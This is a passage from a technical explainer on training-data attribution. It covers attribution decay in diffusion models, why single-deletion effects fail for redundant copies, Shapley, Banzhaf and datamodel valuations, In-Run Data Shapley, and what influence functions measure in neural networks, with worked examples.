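Ablation switches off the components that were trained on the deleted unit, but they also learned from other data, so this changes the model more than the deletion would. This probably makes the radius too large, which doesn't weaken a claim that the radius is small, but it might also affect how the radius changes with dataset size. In the earlier *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) compared ablation with retraining only indirectly. For each of 1,024 generated images, they checked whether the eight most influential training images included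 any of the eight most similar ones. This happened 272 times with ablation and 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The counts are close, but the two methods could still have ranked different images as most influential.

In a more direct check in 2026, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch: one on 256 handwritten digits, one on 1,024, and one for each possible single deletion from either set. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. Retraining adds random variation, which a later section discusses, but this result shows that attribution decay is not just a product of the ensemble, at least for small sets of simple images.

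Deleting one image out of 8,192 is also a smaller change than deleting one out of 256. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford split the digits randomly into 96 units and deleted one unit at a time, so that each deletion removed about 1% of the data whatever the size of the training set. The radius still fell as the training set grew. But a plain average would behave the same way. Deleting a random 1% of a list of numbers moves the mean less when the list is longer, because a larger random group resembles the whole list more closely. Going from 256 numbers to 8,192 would shrink the typical movement by a factor of between five and six. So we can't tell from this result whether the generated images depend on redundant data or depend slightly on nearly everything.

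The finding is about diffusion models, and most of the evidence comes from an unusual architecture. Dai and Gifford note that commercial image models train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than their largest training set. The trend they report is an average, and individual outputs can depart from it. Large image models sometimes produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million, and these memorised outputs can remain attributable. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether attribution decay also happens in large language models.

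### Was nothing responsible, or is single removal the wrong measure?

The first possibility is to accept that the zeros mean no single example influenced the output. Dai told MIT that if no single deletion changes the output, "it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any one of them". He and Gifford suggest that this could matter in copyright cases, where a claimant normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work, because an unattributable output seems to be evidence against access.

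Alternatively, single removal may be the wrong measure, as Dai and Gifford's explanation of attribution decay suggests. They conjecture that the features a model needs occur redundantly throughout the training set, so when one unit is removed, others supply the same features. If they are right, attribution decay is a large-scale version of the $k$-copies example, where it would be false to conclude that nothing was responsible.

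Suppose a photograph occurs 100 times in a training set, and the model memorises it and reproduces it almost exactly. If each copy counts as a separate unit, deleting one leaves 99, and the output will probably stay nearly the same. The output's counterfactual radius would then be close to zero, making it unattributable by definition, even though anyone could see which photograph it came from. Dai and Gifford come close to this point when they observe that removing duplicates is generally thought to reduce memorisation, but might make outputs easier to attribute.

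I think the narrow claim holds, because single units often made little difference to an image in Dai and Gifford's experiments. But they say they have not ruled out attribution to larger groups, and their results don't support the broader conclusion that no identifiable part of the data influences a generated image. In their 2024 experiments, deleting every image of one class generally made the model produce fewer images of that class, whether they used ablation or retraining. The one apparent exception was pullovers, which seemed to become more common after retraining, probably because the classifier confused them with dresses and shirts.

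Those experiments did not test combinations of units, so it is unknown how small a group could substantially change a particular image. There may be no such small group, because an image might depend slightly on a hundred thousand training images, as a mean depends on every number in a long list. Deleting any one of them would then have a tiny effect, as it does when the training data contains redundant copies. But one could add up these effects to estimate what deleting a thousand images would do, which gives the wrong answer when there are redundant copies.

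### Why single effects do not add up

For a fixed query, the influence function's first-order estimate for a group is, by construction, the sum of its estimates for the members. The effects of actual removals do not add up this way, even for a mean. Adding a second 10 to the earlier training set gives 1, 2, 3, 10, 10, with a mean of 5.2. Deleting one 10 lowers the mean to 4, a change of $-1.2$, so two such effects sum to $-2.4$. Deleting both lowers the mean to 2, a change of $-3.2$. The second deletion has a larger effect because the remaining 10 is further from the mean and makes up a larger share of the data.

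Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. If the data contain $c$ copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With two or more copies, this ratio is always greater than $c$. For the two 10s, the leverage is $\frac{1}{5}$ and the ratio is 2.67. As $ch$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit, because the copies almost entirely determine the model's predictions for inputs like theirs. For the rare word, $ch$ was close to 1. Examples that are similar but not identical can interact in the same way, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their single effects.

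Earlier experiments had made additive estimates look surprisingly useful. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested them on logistic regression with five datasets. For each dataset, they constructed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They built most groups from similar examples because they expected the influence function to be least accurate for such groups. They then compared its predictions with the results of retraining. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, sometimes far too small.

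Some of this agreement may come from mixing groups of very different sizes, since larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. But Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arose naturally. In a language dataset written by crowdworkers, they treated each worker's examples as a group, and the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were still 0.77 to 0.86.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the predictions worked so well. Much of the error came from the curvature term that was also missing in the example of the mean of four numbers. When they recomputed the Hessian without the group and took one step towards the new minimum, the estimates were much closer to the actual effects on most of their datasets. On artificial data, this better approximation could have the opposite sign to the influence function's estimate. They concluded that the high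 correlations depended on properties of real datasets that nobody had identified, and left open whether neural networks would show the same pattern.

### Finding the most influential group

If no group is specified in advance, researchers have to search for one. Hu and colleagues study the problem of finding at most $k$ examples whose removal increases a chosen behaviour the most. Trying every group is infeasible, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000. The usual shortcut is greedy ranking, which scores each example once and takes the $k$ examples with the highest scores.

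Greedy ranking, which picks the examples with the largest individual effects, can miss the most influential group when examples are redundant. Suppose a training set includes two identical examples, A and A′, and removing both raises the behaviour by 1, but removing only one has no effect. Removing example C raises it by 0.1, and removing D raises it by 0.05. Greedy ranking picks C and D, whose removal together raises the behaviour by 0.15. The best pair is A and A′, which have the lowest individual scores. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and they prove that it can mislead greedy ranking in linear regression even when the effect of removing each example alone is exact.

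They prove the same for cancellation, where removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. Take the original numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, whose mean of 4 gives a squared loss of 1 on a test value of 5. Deleting the 1 reduces the loss to 0 and deleting the 2 reduces it to 0.11, so these are the two best single deletions for reducing the loss. Deleting both moves the mean to 6.5 and raises the loss to 2.25. In this example the mean overshoots the test value, but Hu and colleagues show that cancellation can also occur when the behaviour is a linear function of the parameters, because of how the examples' inputs interact.

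An adaptive version of the greedy method deletes the best example, refits the model, and scores the remaining examples again before choosing the next. With the four numbers, it deletes the 1 and then stops because no further deletion would reduce the loss. Hu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if that pair includes the most influential single example. In their experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, it also did better than one-pass ranking at every group size they tried. However, the method has to refit the model for every example it selects, which took so much computation for the neural network that they had to use approximations.

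Refitting does not help with A and A′, because the adaptive method deletes C first and the two copies still score 0 afterwards. Greedy methods are guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible total if each further deletion adds less as the group grows. Copies break this condition, because the last deletion adds the most. Hu and colleagues think actual group effects are unlikely to meet it, and so expect even approximate solutions to be hard to find.

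The same weakness matters when people use influence scores to choose which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tested this by selecting between 500 and 5,000 images and training a small network from scratch on each selection. Images chosen by ordinary influence scores gave worse results than images chosen at random, because the selections left out entire classes. The paper proposes adding a term for interactions between examples to fix this.

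Someone who already has a group in mind, such as one newspaper's articles, doesn't need to search for one. Methods such as *GUDA* save compute by using unlearning, a short extra round of training on the finished model, instead of retraining without each group. Even exact retraining could miss the newspaper's contribution if other sites in the training data had reprinted its articles.

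## Influence as an average over many training subsets

Deleting one of several identical copies changes nothing because the other copies are still there. Measuring a copy's effect requires training sets that don't contain the others. Influence can therefore also be defined as the average change in the model's behaviour when the example is added to many different subsets of the training data.

Let $U(S)$ be the behaviour of a model trained on the subset $S$. Most work in this area uses accuracy on a test set, but any behaviour at a query will do. The marginal contribution of $z_k$ to a subset that does not contain it is

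$$U(S \cup \{z_k\}) - U(S).$$

This is the behaviour with the example minus the behaviour without it, so a positive value means that the example raises the behaviour. The leave-one-out effect is the same difference with the sign reversed, computed only for the full training set. Each definition below also averages over other subsets, and the definitions differ in how much weight they give each subset.

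### The Shapley value and its axioms

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to machine learning, with training examples as the players and the model's performance as the payoff. They had compensation in mind, such as how much to pay each of 1,000 patients whose records train a disease classifier.

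The Shapley value of $z_k$ is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D}\setminus\{z_k\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S \cup \{z_k\}) - U(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of $z_k$ is the average change when $z_k$ joins the training set, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time and retraining after each addition. Since $z_k$ is equally likely to come at any point in a random order, every subset size from 0 to $n-1$ gets the same total weight.

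Four axioms justify this choice of weights.

- Efficiency: the scores of all the examples add up to $U(\mathcal{D})$, if a model trained on nothing counts as zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that contribute equally to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: an example that never changes the behaviour gets zero.
- Additivity: if the behaviour is a sum of two others, such as the losses on two test examples, each score is the sum of the scores for those two.

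Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four. Ghorbani and Zou list only the last three and claim that these determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. They also say that leave-one-out violates their conditions. Both claims are wrong, because leave-one-out satisfies all three. It gives equal scores to examples that contribute equally and zero to an example that never matters, and its scores add across behaviours. It does not satisfy efficiency, so the case for Shapley over leave-one-out depends on whether the scores should add up to the total.

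### The Banzhaf value

Yongchan Kwon and James Zou argued in 2021 that machine learning can do without efficiency. Model performance is often not directly related to money, and someone looking for bad data needs only a ranking. Without this axiom, there is a whole family of rules, the semivalues, each of which weights marginal contributions according to the size of the subset. Shapley and leave-one-out are both semivalues. So is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the 1960s, which gives every subset the same weight:

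$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D}\setminus\{z_k\}}\big[U(S \cup \{z_k\}) - U(S)\big].$$

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, preferred the Banzhaf value because its rankings are more stable when training is random. They scored 20 images from CIFAR-10, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. Rankings from different runs were nearly uncorrelated for leave-one-out and Shapley, with average rank correlations of 0.001 and 0.038, compared with 0.856 for Banzhaf.

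They also proved how much noise in $U$ a ranking can tolerate. Suppose one example adds at least $\tau$ more to $U$ than another, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in $U$ that could reverse their order. It is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, less than $\tau(n-1)$ for Shapley and $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ for Banzhaf, the largest of any semivalue. An adversary does the most damage by corrupting the subsets with the most weight, and Banzhaf weights all subsets equally. Its margin grows exponentially because the error is a total over all $2^n$ subsets, and it amounts to tolerating an error of only about $\tau/2$ in each one.

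Stability makes a ranking easier to use, but it doesn't show that the ranking measures the right thing. For example, ranking documents by length is perfectly stable. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight of 13 datasets and worse on four.

The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. One trains models on random subsets that include each example with probability one half, then subtracts the average behaviour of the models trained without $z_k$ from that of the models trained with it, so every model helps to score every example. Wang and Jia prove that no distribution over subsets allows this simple subtraction for the Shapley value. They also bound the number of models needed to get every score within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the logarithm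 of $n$. Few attribution methods have such a guarantee, but it is hard to use when single examples have small effects. If the values of two examples differ by 0.001, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.0005 for us to be sure of their order, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is then four million.

### Subsampled influence and datamodels

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reached a similar average while trying to estimate leave-one-out effects. The behaviour they measured was the probability that a model classifies a given test image correctly. They calculated that even a rough direct estimate for every image in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs, so they fixed a subset size $m$ and defined subsampled influence as the average marginal contribution of $z_k$ to random subsets of $m-1$ other examples. When $m = n$, this is the leave-one-out effect. They trained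 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet, each on 70% of the data. They relate the case of $m = n/2$ to the Shapley value, but the average they describe, over uniformly random subsets, is the Banzhaf value.

A datamodel has a different purpose, which is to predict. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many networks on random subsets, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and recorded the hard margin on each test image. For each image they then fitted a linear function of which examples were present,

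$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{z_i \in S}\beta_i,$$

so that $g(S)$ came as close as possible to $U(S)$. The weight $\beta_k$ is the influence score of $z_k$. They also added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only some of the training data.

A sum of separate contributions predicts the result of training a neural network surprisingly well. On new random subsets of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99, after averaging out training noise. Ilyas and colleagues then used the same weights on a different kind of subset, the full training set with chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images removed. The rank correlation between the predicted effects of removal and those measured by retraining was 0.98. They also estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images, chosen separately for each test image, would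 cause about half of the test images to be misclassified. They checked 300 test images by retraining, and for over 90% of them the estimated removal was large enough to cause misclassification. They say they have very little justification for why a linear function should work.

### Three copies under each definition

In the earlier example of a copied document, with $k = 3$ copies, the behaviour is 1 if the training subset contains at least one copy and 0 otherwise. Adding the first copy changes the behaviour in only one of the four possible combinations of the other two, when both are absent. Suppose the datamodel's subsets include each example independently with probability $a$.

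| Other copies present | Gain from adding the first | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Datamodel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | $(1-a)^2$ |
| Second only | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | $a(1-a)$ |
| Third only | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | $a(1-a)$ |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | $a^2$ |
| **Score of each copy** | | **0** | **1/3** | **1/4** | $(1-a)^2$ |
| **Sum over three copies** | | **0** | **1** | **3/4** | $3(1-a)^2$ |

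The Shapley score is 1/3 because the first copy comes before the other two in a third of all orders. The datamodel column follows from least squares. When the examples enter independently and there is no penalty on the weights, $\beta_k$ is the average behaviour with the example minus the average without it. With the first copy present, the behaviour is always 1. Without it, the behaviour is 0 only if the other two are also absent, which has probability $(1-a)^2$, so the average is $1-(1-a)^2$. Subtracting gives

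$$\beta_k = 1 - \big[1-(1-a)^2\big] = (1-a)^2.$$

At $a = 0.5$, each copy's datamodel score, $(1-a)^2$, is 0.25. This is also its Banzhaf value, and the two scores agree for any behaviour at that sampling rate. At $a = 0.9$ the datamodel score is 0.01. At $a = 0.1$ it is 0.81, and the three copies' scores sum to 2.43, although removing all the copies changes the behaviour by only 1. A datamodel uses a single sampling rate, but averaging $(1-a)^2$ over every $a$ between 0 and 1 gives 1/3, the Shapley value. Averaging datamodel scores in this way gives the Shapley value for any behaviour.

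The definitions diverge further with more copies. Each of ten copies gets a Shapley value of 1/10, but its Banzhaf value is $(1/2)^9$, or about 0.002, and the ten Banzhaf values sum to only 0.02. A random half of the data almost always contains at least one of the other nine copies, so Banzhaf gives each copy almost no credit, much as leave-one-out does.

Ilyas and colleagues saw this pattern in real images. For one test image, the datamodel with $\alpha = 0.1$ found a set of near-duplicates that the one with $\alpha = 0.5$ missed. They suggest that small subsets reveal dependence on large groups because they sometimes leave out a whole group. But small subsets make dependence on just a few images harder to detect, because those images are usually missing along with many others. The most useful $\alpha$ varied with the task.

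Feldman and Zhang counted a training image as influential for a test image if its score was at least 0.15. In ImageNet, 1,462 test images had at least one such influence from a memorised training image of the same class, and 1,298 of these had only one. By the same arithmetic, each of two interchangeable images would score about 0.3 with 70% subsets, but each of three would score about 0.09 and fall below the threshold. The counts therefore leave out test images for which any one of three interchangeable training images would have been enough.

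### Small subsets and fair shares

One objection to the Shapley value is that it gives much of its weight to models that nobody would deploy. With 50,000 training examples, a tenth of the weight falls on subsets of fewer than 5,000. Ghorbani and Zou's main estimation algorithm relies on small subsets even more. It adds examples in a random order until performance is close to that of the full model, then stops training and counts later contributions as zero, so it ignores contributions to the models most like the one in use.

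The Banzhaf value gives very small subsets almost no weight, since nearly every random subset of a 50,000-example training set has between 24,600 and 25,400 members. But a model trained on half of the data is still not the deployed model, and the ten copies get little credit when small subsets are left out. A copy affects the model differently from a useless document only in subsets that lack the other copies, and few half-size subsets lack all nine. Any average that gives credit to redundant examples therefore has to include training sets unlike the real one.

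The fairness axioms raise a separate problem because they concern how to divide payment. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the Shapley value as a concept for "fair profit attribution". If three people each supply a copy of the same document, it is sensible to give each of them a third of the payment. But deleting one copy would have an effect of 0 and deleting all three would have an effect of 1, so a score of 1/3 doesn't measure the effect of either deletion. The efficiency axiom makes the scores sum to the total effect even when the effects of the individual deletions don't.

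Marginal contributions are causal effects, since each compares two models that differ by one example. A semivalue averages these effects over randomly chosen backgrounds, so the user has to say why that way of choosing the background is the relevant one. Shapley's uniqueness settles which attribution framework to use only for people who already want a division that satisfies all four axioms, although Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) claim in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that it removes the ambiguity. To predict what happens when a random tenth of the data is removed, a datamodel fitted on 90% subsets is the more natural choice, and it gives each copy 0.01.

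### Dependence on the rest of the dataset

A document's Shapley value depends on the rest of the dataset, and can fall from 1 to 1/2 when someone else supplies a copy. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this dependence on a fixed dataset a "fundamental limitation" and studies an alternative that averages an example's Shapley value over datasets drawn from the same population. This average suits a buyer who wants to know what a kind of data is usually worth, but it doesn't describe one particular training set.

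Ghorbani and Zou consider the dependence "reasonable and desirable", and for explaining a model this seems right, because what an example adds depends on what else the model learned from. In one experiment, they valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, and the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. They suggest that this explains the negative value.

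If suppliers are paid according to their scores, the dependence gives them an incentive to cheat. Suppose two people each supply one copy and receive 1/2 under Shapley. If one of them uploads a second copy, each of the three copies is worth 1/3, and that person's share rises to 2/3. Under Banzhaf, the extra copy adds nothing to that person's share, because each copy is worth 1/4 and the two still total 1/2. The honest supplier's score falls under both rules.

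### The cost, and Shapley values within one run

All these averages require retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.5 million for $\alpha = 0.1$. Each $\alpha = 0.5$ model took only 17 seconds to train on one GPU, whereas a large language model takes far more computation. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one full network and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times as fast, but it found 38 memorised training images in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The other layers had already learned from all the images, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its influence.

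Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by defining influence differently. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each gradient step of the actual training run as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and the payoff for any subset of them is how much the query's loss falls when only that subset contributes to the step. An example's total score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

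For a small step of size $\eta$ from weights $w_t$, this has a simple approximation. With the sign chosen so that positive means helpful, the value of $z_k$ at step $t$ is

$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(q;w_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z_k;w_t) \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;w_t)^{\top}H_q\sum_{z_j \in \text{batch}}\nabla\ell(z_j;w_t),$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term alone is the idealised form of TracIn, computed at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. The second accounts for overlap between examples in the batch. Both come from products of gradients that the method can compute during training, without storing a gradient for each example. In tests with a small GPT-2 model, the first-order version took about as long as ordinary training and the second-order version about twice as long. Their errors in predicting the loss change at a single step were generally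 below 10% and 4%.

To see the effect of the redefinition on the three copies, suppose the model is one number $w$, starting at 0, with loss $(1-w)^2$ on both the document and the query. If all three copies are in the same batch and $\eta = 1/6$, the step takes $w$ to 1 and the loss falls by 1. Each copy's gradient is $-2$, so the first term gives each copy $\frac{1}{6}\times 4 = \frac{2}{3}$, and the three scores sum to twice the actual fall. The second term is $\frac{1}{72}\times 24 = \frac{1}{3}$, and subtracting it gives each copy the correct score of $\frac{1}{3}$.

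If the copies come in three successive batches, with $\eta = 1/2$, the first moves $w$ to 1 and gets a score of 1. The other two get 0 because there is nothing left to learn. The symmetry axiom still holds for the game as Wang, Mittal and colleagues define it, but identical documents now get different scores because of their order in training. The score of 1 also doesn't predict the effect of removing the first copy, since the second would then have moved $w$ to 1. In-run values describe only the run that took place. Each step's game starts from the weights that run had reached, so it leaves out how a missing example would have changed the later steps.

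Such a record can still be useful. Wang, Mittal and colleagues scored a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, a public collection of text, and found that about 16% of the documents had negative second-order values. When they retrained without those documents, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Their claim about copyright is weaker. They took a Wikipedia passage about a musician and had GPT-4 write new text on a similar topic. Among roughly 320,000 training documents, the original passage ranked around 142nd on average for such text by their method, compared with about 20,900th by word overlap. They conclude that training data can deserve compensation even when the output does not resemble it. But the ranking shows only that the passage's gradients aligned well with those of the new text, and they did not retrain without the passage to check whether the model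 would handle that text differently.

The formula also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, in which a step is the sum of the examples' gradients. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales the gradients, so the contributions no longer simply add up. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used the plain version as a stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) starts from the observation that the original method does not extend directly to Adam.

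## What influence functions measure in a neural network

Researchers often compute influence functions for neural networks, although networks can violate all four assumptions behind the method. With some numerical fixes, the formula still returns a score, but it is less clear what that score measures.

### How networks break each assumption

The classical derivation assumed that the training loss has a unique minimum. A network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that predicts $ab\,x$ from an input $x$ can violate this assumption. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, its squared loss is $(ab-1)^2$, so every pair with $ab=1$ is a minimum, including $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$. The starting point determines which minimum training reaches. When someone removes an example from a real network's data and retrains, part of the change may come from reaching a different minimum.

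A weaker version of the result holds without convexity. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al.) proves that a local minimum with an invertible Hessian moves smoothly when an example's weight changes slightly, and that the usual formula gives the rate. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end at the shifted minimum.

The Hessian is often not invertible either. At $(1,1)$, the tiny network's Hessian is

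$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, are 4 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ equally, which barely changes the prediction. In large networks most eigenvalues lie near zero, and some are negative, so the loss curves downward in those directions. Schioppa and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier called a ResNet, where regularisation was only around 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make that Hessian positive definite. With less, the formula has the wrong sign along that direction, as if giving an example more weight made the model fit it worse.

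Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 again, with a mean of 4, and suppose training stops at $\theta=3$. If we remove the 10 and continue training, $\theta$ falls to 2, a change of −1. But if we keep the 10 and continue, $\theta$ rises to 4, a change of +1. The −1 mixes the effect of removing the 10 with the effect of finishing training. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −2, the leave-one-out effect.

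The remaining assumption is smoothness, which many networks violate because they use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. This may not be the main problem. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports the same loss of accuracy in influence estimates for deeper networks, whether the units were ReLU or smooth.

### The fragility experiments

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 on a small convolutional network was one of the few reported successes outside convex models. To find out which other networks it would extend to, Basu and colleagues varied the depth, width, architecture, dataset, test example and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). In most cases, they measured the true effect of an example by removing it and continuing training from the trained weights, as Koh and Liang had done.

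One study began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, where it could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between influence scores and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. Replacing the exact inverse with the usual iterative estimate made little difference, so that approximation was not the main cause of the low correlations.

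Basu and colleagues tested Koh and Liang's network and confirmed the good agreement for the training images with the highest scores. The agreement was much worse for images at the 30th percentile of the scores, which the original experiment had not tested. Even among the top images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

The rank correlation was generally lower for larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, networks trained with weight decay had correlations of 0.87 (the small network), 0.51 (LeNet, with 44,000 parameters) and 0.22 (ResNet-50). On CIFAR-10, however, weight decay lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 from 0.69 to 0.42. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images.

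On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images tried. But the retraining was unreliable, since two more passes through the full dataset, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. Basu and colleagues doubted that removing one image could have an effect large enough to detect amid such changes, so we cannot tell from the low correlations whether the formula was wrong.

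Later work questioned both the findings and the way they were tested. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions. The most influential response, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), argued that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

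### Five parts of the gap

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between the result of retraining and the influence function's estimate into five parts. They started with the network retrained from scratch without an example and changed one thing at a time until they reached the estimate.

- The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights instead of the original initial weights.
- The proximity gap comes from adding a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Damping has this effect, as shown below.
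- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's current predictions, so that continued training no longer improves the model's fit to everything else.
- Linearisation error comes from replacing the network and its loss with local approximations.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse-matrix product only approximately, here with LiSSA.

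They measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set, and repeated this for 20 randomly chosen deletions. For logistic regression, all five parts were zero to three decimal places. The table shows the results for three of their neural networks. The scales differ between models, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Part | Small network, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, text |
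|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for nearly all of the discrepancy between influence functions and retraining. Linearisation and solver errors were largest for the two-layer transformer language model, and even there they made up only about 5% of the total. A better solver would therefore do little to reduce the discrepancy.

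The large warm-start gap conflicts with an earlier check by Basu and colleagues, in which retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. Like Basu and colleagues, they found that weight decay helps, since it shrank all five. The linearisation error was tiny for single deletions but rose sharply when they removed larger shares of the training data, so the results above do not carry over to large groups.

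### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues propose that influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the model obtained by starting at the trained weights, penalising movement away from them and preserving the current predictions. It differs from the influence estimate only because of linearisation and solver errors.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. Write $f(x_i;\theta)$ for the network's output on example $i$ and $L_i(y)$ for the loss on that example when the output is $y$. If the weight of $z_k$ changes by $\epsilon$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

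$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\hat\theta)\big)\;+\;\epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training set. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the height of the loss at the new output $y$ above its tangent at the old output $\hat y$:

$$D_i(y,\hat y)=L_i(y)-L_i(\hat y)-\nabla L_i(\hat y)^\top(y-\hat y).$$

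For the squared loss $(y-t_i)^2$, this simplifies to $(y-\hat y)^2$. The target $t_i$ cancels, and the model's own prediction takes its place. The same happens with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

The second term changes the weight of the example under study, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes that example. Bae and colleagues write this term with a minus sign because they define $\epsilon$ as the amount of weight taken away. The third term keeps the parameters near their current values, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

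At $\epsilon=0$, the first and third terms are both zero at $\hat\theta$ and cannot be negative anywhere, provided the loss is convex in the network's output, as common losses are. So $\hat\theta$ is a minimum of this objective even if training stopped early. The derivative then follows in the same way as before. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output on example $i$ with respect to the parameters. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

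$$\frac1n\sum_i J_i(\theta)^\top\big[\nabla L_i(f(x_i;\theta))-\nabla L_i(f(x_i;\hat\theta))\big]+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta)+\lambda(\theta-\hat\theta)=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The square bracket is zero at $\hat\theta$, so the term containing the derivative of $J_i$ vanishes. The derivative of the bracket itself is $\nabla^2L_i\,J_i\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$, where $\nabla^2L_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. This leaves

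$$(G+\lambda I)\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)=0,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_iJ_i^\top\,\nabla^2L_i\,J_i,$$

and therefore

$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $G$ is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. Researchers often substitute it for the Hessian because it has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the output, so any positive damping makes it invertible. It leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs. As a result, $G$ only approximates the Hessian of the ordinary training loss, but it is exact for the PBRF.

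In the example where training stopped at 3, with $\lambda=0$, removing the 10 gives a PBRF of 0.67, a change of −2.33. The influence function evaluated at 3 estimates this change as −1.75. If training had reached the mean of 4, the PBRF would give a change of −2, which is the ordinary leave-one-out effect.

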